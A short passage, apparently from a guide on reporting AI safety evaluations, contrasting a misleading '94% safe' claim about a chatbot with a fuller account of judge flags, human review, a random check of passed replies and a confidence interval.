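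For chatbot A, "the judge found that 94% of replies were safe" would be true but misleading. A better statement would be: "The judge flagged 585 of 10,000 replies. Staff read all of these and confirmed 90 as unsafe. They also read 200 replies chosen at random from those the judge had passed and found none unsafe. At 95% confidence, between 0.9% and 2.3% of the 10,000 replies were unsafe."
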